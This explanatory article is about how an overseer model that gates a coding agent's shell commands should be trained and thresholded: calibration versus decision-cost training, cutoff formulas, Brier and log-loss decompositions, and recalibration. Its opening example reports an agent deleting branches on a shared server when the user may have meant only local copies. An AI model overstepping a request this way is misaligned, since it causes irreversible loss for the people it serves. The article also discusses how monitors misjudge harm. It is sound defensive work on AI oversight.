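# Should uncertainty estimates in AI oversight be tuned for calibration or for decisions?

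## How an overseer's score becomes a decision

A coding agent is a language model that does programming work by reading files, editing them and running commands in a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. Most of these commands are harmless, but a few do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base) and the agent issued a command that deleted branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

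To catch commands like this one, developers can put a second model between the agent and the machine. This overseer scores each proposed action for harm before it runs. Based on the score, a rule called the gate allows the action, blocks it, or sends it to a person to decide.

The developers of an overseer can train it so that a score of 3% means a 3% chance of harm, and then work out how high a score has to be before the gate intervenes. Or they can train it directly to limit the damage from harmful commands that run and harmless ones that don't, and accept whatever scores achieve that. The two aims would coincide for a perfect model, but real overseers make errors, and the developers' choice of aim determines which errors they tolerate.

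### Where the cutoff comes from

Suppose that an action has probability p of being harmful. If the gate allows it, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of letting a harmful action run. If the gate blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false_alarm, where C_false_alarm is the cost of stopping a harmless one. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_false_alarm < p × C_miss,

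and solving for p gives the cutoff:

p > C_false_alarm / (C_false_alarm + C_miss).

Elkan (2001) derived the rule in a slightly more general form in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and it has been standard in machine learning since. The cutoff depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%, and if a miss is 49 times as bad, it is 1/50, or 2%. For example, fifty actions with a 2% chance of harm each will include, on average, one harmful action. Allowing all fifty would then result in one miss, which is as bad as the 49 false alarms that would result from blocking them all.

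So a gate that guards against serious harm should stop many actions that are almost certainly fine. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which can be right to refuse a large credit card purchase that is most likely legitimate. The cutoff also depends on the stakes. In his example, refusing a purchase gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 in customer annoyance if it was not. Approving a purchase loses the whole amount if it was fraudulent and earns 2% of it otherwise. To minimize its expected cost, the bank should refuse a $10 purchase when the chance of fraud is above about 40%, and a $1,000 purchase when it is above about 4%. A gate on shell commands could likewise have one cutoff for deleting a temporary file and a much lower one for changing a production database.

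The formula contains an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that stopping a harmful action costs nothing. That is roughly true of automatic blocking. It is false when the gate sends the action to a person, because the reviewer spends the same few minutes whether the action turns out harmful or not. In that case the expected cost of escalating is simply C_escalate, the expected cost of allowing is still p × C_miss, and the gate should escalate when

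p > C_escalate / C_miss.

Meteorologists call this second version the cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, credits to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). Someone can pay C to protect against bad weather, or pay nothing and lose L if the weather comes. They should pay whenever the chance of bad weather is above C/L. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) reaches the same rule for language-model agents that can hand a decision to a human, but states it in terms of the agent's chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation, the agent should go ahead only when it is at least 75% likely to be correct, which means its chance of error is at most 25%.

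The two formulas are consistent. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) shows how to get from one to the other by measuring each outcome against what perfect foresight would have cost. Even with perfect foresight, someone facing a real storm would have paid C for protection, so the avoidable cost of a miss is L − C. The avoidable cost of a false alarm is C. With these values, the denominator of the first formula is C + (L − C) = L, so the cutoff is again C/L.

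Mistakes can come from the bookkeeping. Elkan criticizes the cost table of a well-known loan data set, which lists a cost to the bank of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for turning away one who would have repaid, and 0 for turning away a defaulter. He argues that the two entries for refusal should be equal, because a refused loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied. He is right that the table gives wrong totals, but it still gives the right decisions, since both the original table and his corrected version lead the bank to refuse above a one-in-six chance of default. Decisions can go wrong when someone takes the penalty for a miss from one convention and uses it in the other's formula. With a miss at 49, the error is trivial (1/49 instead of 1/50), but with a miss at 4, it moves the cutoff from 20% to 25%.

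The first convention suits a gate that blocks on its own. Anthropic reports that a false alarm in auto mode only makes the agent retry once, after which it usually finds another way. The second convention suits a gate that can only allow an action or ask a person about it, as long as that person reliably recognizes the harm. A gate that can allow, ask or block has to compare three expected losses. It may then allow actions with low scores, ask a person about those with middling scores, and block those with high scores.

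### A running example

The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and the share of harmful actions is probably far higher than among the actions a gate on a coding agent would screen. An agent proposes 1,000 actions, which fall into three groups. A false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 49, so the cutoff is 2%.

| Group | Chance of harm | Harmful | Harmless | Cost if allowed | Cost if blocked |
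|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 actions | 1% | 6 | 594 | 294 | 594 |
| 300 actions | 3% | 9 | 291 | 441 | 291 |
| 100 actions | 60% | 60 | 40 | 2,940 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 7.5% | 75 | 925 | 3,675 | 925 |

Allowing everything gives a total loss of 3,675, and blocking everything gives 925. The best policy picks the response with the lower loss in each group, so it allows the 1% group and blocks the other two, for a total loss of 294 + 291 + 40 = 625. Nearly half of that comes from the six harmful actions in the 1% group. Any cutoff that blocked them would also block the group's 594 harmless actions, which would increase the total loss.

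Any overseer would block the 60% group, even one that estimated it at 30% or 95%. The 1% and 3% groups differ by only two percentage points, but they lie on opposite sides of the cutoff, so a small error in the 3% estimate could change the decision.

Under the second convention, the same situation has an escalation cost of 1 and a harm cost of 50. Allowing everything then costs 3,750, escalating everything costs 1,000, and the best policy costs 700. Each total is 75 higher than under the first convention, one unit for every harmful action, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change. Relative economic value, a measure from weather forecasting, is the same under both conventions. *GenCast* describes it as comparing a forecast with a constant forecast based only on the base rate and with a perfect forecast. Under the first convention, the best constant policy costs 925 and perfect foresight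 costs 0, so the policy that costs 625 closes 300/925 of the gap, about 32%. Under the second, the fraction is (1,000 − 700)/(1,000 − 75), which is also 300/925.

### Measuring the scores

In the cutoff formula, p is the true chance of harm. Whether an overseer's scores can be used as p depends on two separate properties.

An overseer's scores are calibrated when, among actions scored at p, a share p turns out to be harmful. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to weather forecasting and reprints a table from 1920 in which rain fell on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecast chance was between 40% and 49%. Those forecasts were somewhat low. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, not of a single one. In the running example, an overseer that gives the three groups 1%, 3% and 60% is perfectly calibrated. So is one that gives every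 action 7.5%, since 75 of the 1,000 are harmful.

Discrimination is how well the scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones, whatever their absolute level. A common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful action scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting as half. With scores of 1%, 3% and 60%, the harmful action scores higher in 62,737.5 of the 69,375 possible pairs, with ties counted this way, so the AUROC is 0.904. Giving every action the same score yields an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.

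An overseer can be calibrated but unable to separate right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* illustrates this with a classifier that gets half of its images right. An estimate of 50% for every image is calibrated but doesn't help decide which answers to hand to an expert. An overconfident estimate, 90% for images where the classifier is right 80% of the time and 70% for images where it is right 20% of the time, sorts them well, provided that someone sets the cutoff between the two. Finding that cutoff requires examples with known outcomes. The usual procedure, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes as thresholding, is to try possible cutoffs on such examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

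Three summary numbers come up constantly in this literature.

To calculate **expected calibration error**, we sort the scores into bins and find the gap between the average score and the observed frequency of harm in each bin. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. If an overseer gives the three groups scores of 10%, 20% and 90%, the gaps are 9, 17 and 30 percentage points, and the weighted average is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 17 + 0.1 × 30 = 13.5 points, or 0.135.

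**The Brier score** is the squared difference between the score and the outcome, where harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0. If an action with a score of 3% turns out harmful, its Brier score is 0.97², about 0.94; if it turns out harmless, it is 0.03², or 0.0009. (Brier's original version, which Silva Filho and colleagues use, is twice as large.)

**Log loss** is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the overseer gave to what happened. For the same action, it is −ln 0.03, about 3.5, if the action causes harm and −ln 0.97, about 0.03, if it doesn't. Log loss has no upper limit, and a single harmful action with a score of exactly zero makes it infinite.

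The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, meaning they are lowest on average when the model reports the true probability. Expected calibration error is not a proper scoring rule, and Silva Filho and colleagues note that a model can reduce it to zero by giving every case the base rate. They advise using it only together with a proper scoring rule. The table compares four overseers on the running example. Scores are averaged over all 1,000 actions, and the calibration error uses ten bins of equal width.

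| Scores for the 1%, 3% and 60% groups | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss | Cost at the 2% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 1%, 3%, 60% | 0 | 0.904 | 0.0387 | 0.141 | 625 |
| Constant: 7.5% for all | 0 | 0.500 | 0.0694 | 0.266 | 925 |
| Inflated: 10%, 20%, 90% | 0.135 | 0.904 | 0.0612 | 0.254 | 925 |
| Swapped: 3%, 1%, 60% | 0.006 | 0.852 | 0.0390 | 0.151 | 1,075 |

The constant and inflated overseers both lead the gate to block everything, the constant one because it gives every action the same score and the inflated one because its scores are too high. Moving the cutoff to 15% would completely fix the inflated overseer's decisions and reduce its cost to 625, but no cutoff can bring the constant overseer's cost below 925. The two components of the Brier score reflect this difference. The score is the sum of a calibration loss, which relabelling the scores could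 remove, and a refinement loss, which comes from giving harmful and harmless actions the same score. The inflated overseer has a calibration loss of 0.0225 and a refinement loss of 0.0387, while the constant overseer's entire score of 0.0694 is refinement loss.

The swapped overseer does worse than blocking everything, yet its calibration error is tiny and its Brier score is almost as good as the best possible. One reason for the small calibration error is that 1% and 3% fall into the same bin, where their errors partly cancel. A known result, used in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026), explains the Brier score. If the costs of a miss and a false alarm are scaled to add up to 1, a proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes equals the cost of the resulting decisions averaged over all possible cutoffs, with each rule weighting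 the cutoffs differently. The Brier score weights them all equally, and swapping 1% and 3% changes decisions only for cutoffs between those two values, a fiftieth of the range. Log loss weights a cutoff c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 51 at a cutoff of 2% and 4 at 50%, and grows without limit towards either end. Schneider and colleagues consider both weightings poor guesses at the decisions people really face, and they show that no weighting of cutoffs reproduces expected calibration error.

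### Two ways to train an overseer

The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) compares two approaches. In the first, two-stage training (also called predict-then-optimize), developers train the model to predict accurately, using a loss such as log loss that doesn't depend on how the predictions will be used. A separate step, here the cutoff formula, then picks the best decision given those predictions.

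In decision-focused learning, developers include the decision step in training and train the prediction model to minimize the loss from the decisions its predictions lead to. Accuracy then matters only where it improves those decisions, so a small error that changes a decision matters more than a large one that doesn't.

The second approach minimizes the decision loss. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) defines this for a single case as the cost of the chosen decision minus the cost of the best decision had the truth been known in advance. In the running example, the best policy has a decision loss of 625 under either convention (625 − 0, or 700 − 75). Even an overseer with the exact probabilities can't reduce the loss to zero, because it still doesn't know the truth about each case in advance.

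Four positions on how to train the overseer and set its gate are worth separating:

- Train the overseer for calibrated probabilities across the whole range, and compute the cutoff from the costs afterwards.
- Train it on decision loss from the start, so that a model of limited capacity spends that capacity on the distinctions that change what the gate does.
- Require accurate probabilities only around the cutoffs that someone might use, since, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) observes, everywhere else it is enough to know which side of the cutoff a case is on.
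- Fix a limit on how much harm may get through, and set the cutoff from data so that the gate stays within it, without putting a price on a miss.

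## The case for calibrated probabilities and a separate cutoff

Two-stage training leaves how bad each kind of error is out of the overseer's training. Whoever runs the gate then works out a cutoff based on how bad those errors would be for them. Supporters argue that one overseer can then serve people with very different amounts at stake, and that nobody has to retrain it when a policy changes.

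Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of a rain forecast that different people use to decide whether to carry an umbrella, hold a party outdoors, or turn off the sprinklers. Their losses differ from one another and perhaps from the loss that the forecaster used in training. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9, the cutoff for carrying one is a 10% chance of rain. The party host has a different cutoff but can use the same forecast.

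Suppose three companies use the overseer that scores the groups in the running example at 1%, 3% and 60%. A false alarm is a loss of 1 for each company. A miss is a loss of only 9 for a company whose agent works on disposable copies, and 199 for one whose agent works on live systems.

| Cost of a miss | Cutoff | Groups blocked | Total cost | Total cost with a 2% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 60% | 175 | 385 |
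| 49 | 2% | 3% and 60% | 625 | 625 |
| 199 | 0.5% | all | 925 | 1,525 |

If the developers had built the 2% cutoff into the overseer, two of the three companies would pay far more than they need to.

### Why calibrated scores can be taken at face value

The cutoff formula works for an overseer that knows every action's true chance of harm, and Gopalan and Hu prove that it also works for any calibrated overseer, however crude. If the scores are calibrated, the best way to use them is to treat each score as the true probability and choose the response with the lowest expected loss. Conversely, if this is the best way to use the scores whatever the losses are, the scores must be calibrated.

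The proof is short for a gate that can only allow or block. Take all the actions with some score v, and suppose there are n of them. The gate sees only the score, so it has to treat them alike. Because the scores are calibrated, vn of these actions are harmful and (1 − v)n are harmless. Allowing them costs vn × C_miss and blocking them costs (1 − v)n × C_false_alarm, so blocking is cheaper when

v > C_false_alarm / (C_false_alarm + C_miss).

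This is the cutoff formula with the score in place of the true probability. The same comparison applies at every other score, and the total cost is the sum of the costs at each score, so no other rule based on these scores can do better. (Blocking a random share of the n actions would cost something between the two amounts.)

Conversely, suppose that actions with a score of v are harmful at a different rate, q. For some losses, the cutoff lies between v and q. A gate that treats v as the probability of harm then picks the response with the higher expected loss, and its operators would do better to treat v as q.

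This happens if the overseer scores the 1% group at 2.5%. The gate then blocks the group, which raises the group's cost from 294 to 594 and the total from 625 to 925, the same total as blocking everything. The extra 300 is 600 actions times 50 (the sum of the two costs) times the one-percentage-point gap between the true rate and the cutoff. The same mistake would add no cost at the company with a 10% cutoff, because 1% and 2.5% are both below it. Some researchers conclude that calibration matters only near the cutoffs people use.

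Gopalan and Hu also show that, for any payoffs between 0 and 1, trusting miscalibrated scores loses on average at most twice the expected calibration error per decision. Here that error is 0.6 × 1.5 percentage points, or 0.009. With losses of up to 49 on each of 1,000 actions, the limit is 2 × 0.009 × 49 × 1,000 = 882, and the actual loss was 300. A small calibration error therefore gives some protection, but not much when a miss causes so large a loss.

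### Estimating harm without labels

Calibration also lets developers estimate how many mistakes a gate makes without finding out which actions were harmful. This follows from what Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call the "no surprises" guarantee, under which the average loss a user would predict from the scores equals the average loss they actually incur. They pair it with the theorem above, which they call the "no regrets" guarantee.

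*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which needs only addition. An allowed action with a score of s adds s to the expected number of misses, and a blocked one adds 1 − s to the expected number of false alarms. In the running example, the 600 allowed actions give 600 × 0.01 = 6 misses, and the 400 blocked ones give 300 × 0.97 + 100 × 0.40 = 331 false alarms. The estimated cost, 6 × 49 + 331 = 625, is correct. Developers can do the same sum for a cutoff they haven't tried. At 10%, for example, they should expect 15 misses and 40 false alarms.

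The scores also give a range for the number of misses among the 600 allowed actions. If the outcomes are independent, that number will be between 2 and 11 about 96% of the time. An agent that repeats the same mistake would break that assumption, and the true range would be wider.

Kivimäki and colleagues tested the method on eight tabular data sets, estimating each model's performance on 1,000 random batches of 500 cases. When the cases resembled the training data, the estimated accuracy on all eight data sets was on average within half a percentage point of the truth. When they didn't, the results depended on whether the model stayed calibrated. On data from an online tutoring system, the calibration error rose from 0.3% to 32%, and the accuracy estimate was off by 32 percentage points.

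Another of their results matters more for an overseer, because harmful actions are rare. In the unemployment data set, only 3.4% of cases were positive. The model was well calibrated, and its estimate of the share of positives it caught was close to the truth on average, but for a single batch, two standard deviations of the error came to 18 percentage points. Calibration can't make up for the small number of positives in each batch, which was only about 17 out of 500.

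Miscalibration can also make a gate look better than it is. If the overseer scored the 3% group at 1%, the gate would allow 900 actions, and its developers would expect 9 misses and a total cost of 481, but they would get 15 misses and a cost of 775. Their estimate of 481 is below 625, the lowest cost any gate could achieve with these three groups.

### Who sets the costs

A separate cutoff also lets the people who know the cost of a mistake decide how cautious to be. An overseer's developers rarely know what a deleted database would cost each customer, and the customers who do know rarely train models. With calibrated scores, the two sides only have to agree on what the score means. A security team can lower the cutoff after an incident, write down the reason and raise it again later. An auditor can check the developers' scores by collecting actions scored at about 3% and counting how many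 were harmful. If the costs are part of the training loss, the engineer who chose that loss has also made a policy decision that other people may find hard to see or change.

*NEXUS* (2026) describes a gate for tool-using agents that partly follows this approach. A small model scores each plan for risk, a recalibration step turns the score into a probability, and the gate compares that probability with two cutoffs. Recalibration reduced the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5, but the gate may not have needed accurate probabilities. Cutoffs of 0.30 and 0.10 gave the same F1 (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) as cutoffs of 0.75 and 0.70, though the test set had only about 64 synthetic plans.

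The argument is weaker when the people who set the cutoff have labelled examples. They can then use those examples to find the cutoff with the lowest loss, and ICLR Blogposts points out that any score that ranks the actions correctly is enough for this. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) gives an example. It tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on scenarios in which the model acts. One probe on a Qwen model ranked the test cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but with its inherited cutoff, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each of the two classes) was 0.500, no better than chance. Choosing a new cutoff using 12 labelled scenarios raised the balanced accuracy to 0.972 without any change to the probe.

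So calibration is most useful to users who have to set a cutoff without labelled data. It saves users with labelled data some work, because when a cost changes they can calculate the new cutoff with one division instead of searching for it again.

### An overseer that scores everything the same

The main objection to this approach is that calibration is too easy to achieve. The constant overseer from the previous section, which scores every action at 7.5%, is perfectly calibrated, yet its gate blocks everything, for a total loss of 925. The theorem still holds, because no one can do better with a score that never varies. It covers only how to use a given set of scores, not whether other scores would be better.

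ICLR Blogposts traces the problem to the definition of calibration, which concerns the average outcome over all the cases that receive a given score. Those cases may be very different from one another. Its example is an image classifier that is right half the time, and two models that estimate the chance that it is right on each image. The first model gives half of the images 60% and the rest 40%, while the second gives half of them 80% and the rest 20%. If users keep only the images above 50%, the classifier is right on 60% of them with the first model and on 80% with the second. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the second is much better at detecting individual errors.

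A stricter definition would require the right probability for each individual case, but nobody could check it. In the post's example, checking would mean replaying the same day many times to see how often it rained. Gopalan and Hu describe a compromise called multicalibration, which requires the scores to be calibrated within each of many subgroups as well as overall. If the 600 safest actions were one of the subgroups, the constant overseer would fail, because it gives each a 7.5% chance of being harmful when only 1% of them are. With a rich enough set of subgroups, multicalibration does guarantee low losses for a whole family of loss functions at once.

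The more common reply is that developers don't train on calibration alone. They use a proper scoring rule, which also rewards discrimination. The Brier score makes this easy to see. Suppose that a share q of the actions with a score of p are harmful. Their average Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Averaged over all actions, the two terms on the right are the calibration loss and the refinement loss from the previous section. The refinement loss can be split again. If b is the base rate, then the average of q(1 − q) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (q − b)². This gives

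Brier score = average of (p − q)² − average of (q − b)² + b(1 − b).

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the formula to Murphy (1973). Reliability is zero for calibrated scores. Resolution increases as the rate of harm differs more between scores, and it is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty is the Brier score of a constant forecast at the base rate, and no overseer can change it.

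| Scores for the three groups | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 1%, 3%, 60% | 0 | 0.0307 | 0.0694 | 0.0387 |
| Constant: 7.5% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.0694 | 0.0694 |
| Inflated: 10%, 20%, 90% | 0.0225 | 0.0307 | 0.0694 | 0.0612 |

The constant overseer has the worst Brier score of the three, worse even than the badly miscalibrated one. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that other strictly proper scoring rules, including log loss, can be split in the same way. The constant overseer is therefore a good argument against judging overseers by calibration error, but not against training them for accurate probabilities. Reporting accuracy alongside calibration error doesn't solve the problem. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine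 Learning Models*, show that trivial recalibration methods can still look state-of-the-art unless researchers also report a measure such as log loss.

A weakness of this reply is that nearly all of the resolution in the running example (0.0276 of 0.0307) comes from the 60% group, which any sensible gate would block anyway. Separating the 1% group from the 3% group, as the 2% cutoff requires, improves the Brier score by only 0.00008. An overseer with enough data and capacity will still learn to separate them, because the true probabilities give the lowest score, but one with limited data or capacity might not.

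### Correcting the scores after training

Models trained on proper scoring rules are often still miscalibrated. Developers can correct this after training with post-hoc recalibration. They freeze the overseer and run it on actions that it wasn't trained on and whose outcomes they know. Then they fit a function that turns its scores into probabilities matching those outcomes. The gate applies this function to each new score and compares the resulting probability with the cutoff. The method needs only the scores and the outcomes, so it also works for a model whose internals the developers can't see.

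**Temperature scaling** converts a score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by a single parameter, T, and converts the result back to a probability. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled actions. A T above 1 moves scores towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) fitted a T of about 3.27 to a model that decides when an assistant should offer help, which turns a score of 99% into 80%. The correction couldn't change the assistant's decisions, though, because the assistant stepped in at scores above 50% and temperature scaling never moves a score across 50%.

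**Platt scaling** multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also shift all the scores up or down.

**Isotonic regression** sorts the labelled actions by score and finds the observed rate of harm at each score, without assuming a formula that relates the two. Where a higher score has a lower rate than the score just below it, the method pools the two and assigns both their combined rate. It repeats this until the rates never fall as the scores rise, which produces a staircase-shaped curve.

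The table applies each method to the inflated overseer, assuming that the labelled actions match the true rates exactly.

| Method | 10% becomes | 20% becomes | 90% becomes | Cost at the 2% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 90% | 925 |
| Temperature scaling (T = 0.70) | 4.1% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 925 |
| Platt scaling | 1.1% | 2.7% | 60.2% | 625 |
| Isotonic regression | 1% | 3% | 60% | 625 |

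Temperature scaling fails because all three scores are too high, and it can lower the first two only by raising the third. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Temperature scaling couldn't correct tree-based models trained with class weights, while isotonic regression worked best for four of the five models tested. Class weights are a common way to make errors on a rare outcome count more in training, and developers of an overseer may well use them because harmful actions are rare.

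The largest comparison, however, is evidence against isotonic regression. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. For yes-or-no outcomes, Platt scaling on log-odds and two close relatives of it did best on average, and smooth functions generally beat step functions like those isotonic regression produces. Recalibration usually helped on image models, but on one large set of tabular models no method consistently beat leaving the scores alone. The benchmark has no language models, so it is only a rough guide for overseers.

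The amount of labelled data also matters, and harmful examples are scarce in oversight. In a random sample of 300 actions from the 3% group, the observed rate would fall below the 2% cutoff about one time in nine, and the gate would then allow the whole group. Isotonic regression is especially sensitive to small samples. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) notes that it can also give a probability of exactly zero. This happens when none of the examples with the lowest scores are harmful. A gate that used that zero as given would allow the action no matter how much harm it could cause.

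Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, isotonic regression finds a single function that does at least as well on every bounded proper loss, up to a small error, as any other function that preserves the order of the scores. This supports setting the cutoff separately, because developers can recalibrate once without knowing how anyone weighs different kinds of error.

But recalibration can't fix a bad ranking. Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive multiplier, are strictly increasing, so an action that scores higher than another before the correction still does afterwards. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays the same. The set of possible decisions also stays the same, because every cutoff on the new scores corresponds to one on the old scores. For the overseer from the previous section that swaps the 1% and 3% groups, isotonic regression pools the two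 groups at 1.7%. This lowers the cost from 1,075 to 775, and no cutoff on the swapped scores can do better. A function that was free to reorder the scores could recover the full 625, given enough labelled actions to reveal the swap. If the overseer had given both groups the same score, no function of that score could distinguish them.

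## The case for training on the cost of decisions

An overseer's training loss partly determines which groups of actions it merges, and recalibration can't separate them later. Supporters of decision-focused learning conclude that this loss should reflect the decisions the gate will make. They argue that an overseer with limited capacity or data will make some errors, and that training should shift those errors to cases where they don't change what the gate does.

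Liu gives the example of a traveller choosing between two routes. One route always costs 1. The other's cost varies with some feature x, such as the weather, and the traveller should switch routes where its expected cost crosses 1, at about x = 1. A least-squares line fits the data well overall but crosses 1 at about x = 4, so it picks the worse route for any x between 1 and 4. Another line fits the data much less well but crosses 1 in the right place, so its choices are nearly optimal.

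Liu makes a similar point about collecting data. Observations near x = 1 directly reduce wrong choices, while those with x above 4 mostly improve predictions where the choice is already clear. By the same reasoning, developers who can label only a few commands should label borderline ones rather than obviously destructive ones.

The same thing happens in the running example. If an overseer scores the 60% group at 95%, its total Brier score rises by 100 × 0.35² = 12.25, but the gate blocks the group either way. If it scores the 3% group at 1.5%, its Brier score rises by only 300 × 0.015² = 0.07, but the gate then allows the group, which costs an extra 150. The Brier score therefore penalizes the first error about 180 times as heavily as the second, even though only the second changes the gate's decision.

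### Two calibrated overseers

Suppose the overseer has to be very simple because it runs before every command, and it can give only two scores. Model A gives the 1% and 3% groups the same score. Model B gives the 3% and 60% groups the same score. Both models are calibrated, because each score equals the share of harmful actions among those that receive it. The merged group's score is 15/900 = 1.67% for model A and 69/400 = 17.25% for model B.

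| Model | Actions | Score | Harmful | Harmless | Log loss | Brier score | Gate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1.67% | 15 | 885 | 76.3 | 14.75 | allows | 735 |
| A | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 | 67.3 | 24.00 | blocks | 40 |
| **A, total** | 1,000 | | 75 | 925 | **143.6** | **38.75** | | **775** |
| B | 600 | 1% | 6 | 594 | 33.6 | 5.94 | allows | 294 |
| B | 400 | 17.25% | 69 | 331 | 183.9 | 57.10 | blocks | 331 |
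| **B, total** | 1,000 | | 75 | 925 | **217.5** | **63.04** | | **625** |

The first row comes from the 900 actions that model A merges. Each harmful action adds −ln 0.0167 = 4.094 to the log loss and each harmless one adds −ln 0.9833 = 0.0168, for a total of 15 × 4.094 + 885 × 0.0168 = 76.3. The Brier score is 15 × 0.9833² + 885 × 0.0167² = 14.75. Since 1.67% is below the 2% cutoff, the gate allows all 900 actions, and the 15 misses cost 15 × 49 = 735. For the 400 actions that model B merges, the log loss is 69 × 1.7574 + 331 × 0.1893 = 183.9. The gate blocks all 400, at a cost of 331 false alarms.

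Model A is clearly more accurate, with a Brier score almost as good as the 38.67 of an overseer that tells all three groups apart. But its decisions cost 775, while model B's cost 625, the lowest possible. Moving model A's cutoff doesn't help, because blocking everything costs 925 and allowing everything costs 3,675.

Developers who trained on log loss or the Brier score would end up with model A, because separating the 1% group from the 3% group barely improves either measure. An accurate overseer that could give three different scores would separate all three groups and also cost 625, so the argument for decision-focused learning depends on the overseer really being limited.

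Nobody builds an overseer with two scores, but more realistic limits have the same effect. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) gives an example with two features, which we can apply to a gate that blocks harmful actions. The first feature, x₁, tends to be positive for harmful actions and negative for harmless ones. The second, x₂, sets both the typical size of x₁ and how much it varies. The true log-odds of harm are 2x₁/x₂. A linear model is misspecified because it can't represent this ratio, but it can represent the right decision for any single cutoff, because the boundary between blocking and allowing is a straight line. For a cutoff of 2%, the gate should block when x₁ is above about −1.95 × x₂.

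Training the linear model on log loss doesn't find this line. Harmful and harmless actions mirror each other in the example, so the best linear fit scores actions by x₁ alone. Changing the cutoff then moves the boundary sideways but can't tilt it. Finocchiaro and colleagues show that the same linear model can reach the correct boundary if it is trained on a loss that includes the costs.

Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, argue that decision-focused learning helps most when the model is misspecified. A model too simple to represent the true probabilities may still be able to make the right decisions. When some errors are unavoidable, training for accuracy tends to put them among rare cases, while training on decisions puts them where they do little harm. They add that most of the advantage disappears if the model can represent the true probabilities.

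### The SPO loss

The decision loss has a standard form, the "smart predict-then-optimize" (SPO) loss, which Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, introduced for problems such as choosing delivery routes. A decision w has a cost of c × w, where c is unknown when someone has to decide. The model predicts ĉ, and the decision-maker picks w*(ĉ), the best decision if the prediction were true. The loss is

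c × w*(ĉ) − c × w*(c),

where w*(c) is the best decision for the true cost.

For a gate, let w be 1 for blocking and 0 for allowing, and let c be the loss from blocking minus the loss from allowing. c is 1 for a harmless action and −49 for a harmful one, because blocking the harmful action avoids a loss of 49. The gate blocks when ĉ, the predicted value of c, is negative.

| Action | SPO loss if allowed | SPO loss if blocked |
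|---|---|---|
| Harmless (c = 1) | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Harmful (c = −49) | 0 − (−49) = 49 | −49 − (−49) = 0 |

The total SPO loss is therefore the number of false alarms plus 49 times the number of misses, which is a cost-weighted classification error. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove this when both errors have equal weight, so that the SPO loss counts errors.

Predicting c is much the same task as predicting the probability of harm. If an action has probability p of causing harm, the expected value of c is (1 − p) − 49p = 1 − 50p, which is negative when p is above 2%.

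Training for decisions takes less computation for a gate than for many other applications, because a gate only has to compare a number with a cutoff. In many applications, each training step requires solving an optimization problem for every example, and Mandi and colleagues list the computation this takes as a major obstacle.

### Why the loss is hard to train on

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The SPO loss usually gives no such direction. If an overseer scores the 3% group at 1.5% and a small change raises the score to 1.6%, the gate still allows the group and the loss stays the same. The loss changes only when the score crosses the cutoff, where it jumps. As Liu notes, the loss's gradient is zero almost everywhere, even after averaging over uncertain outcomes.

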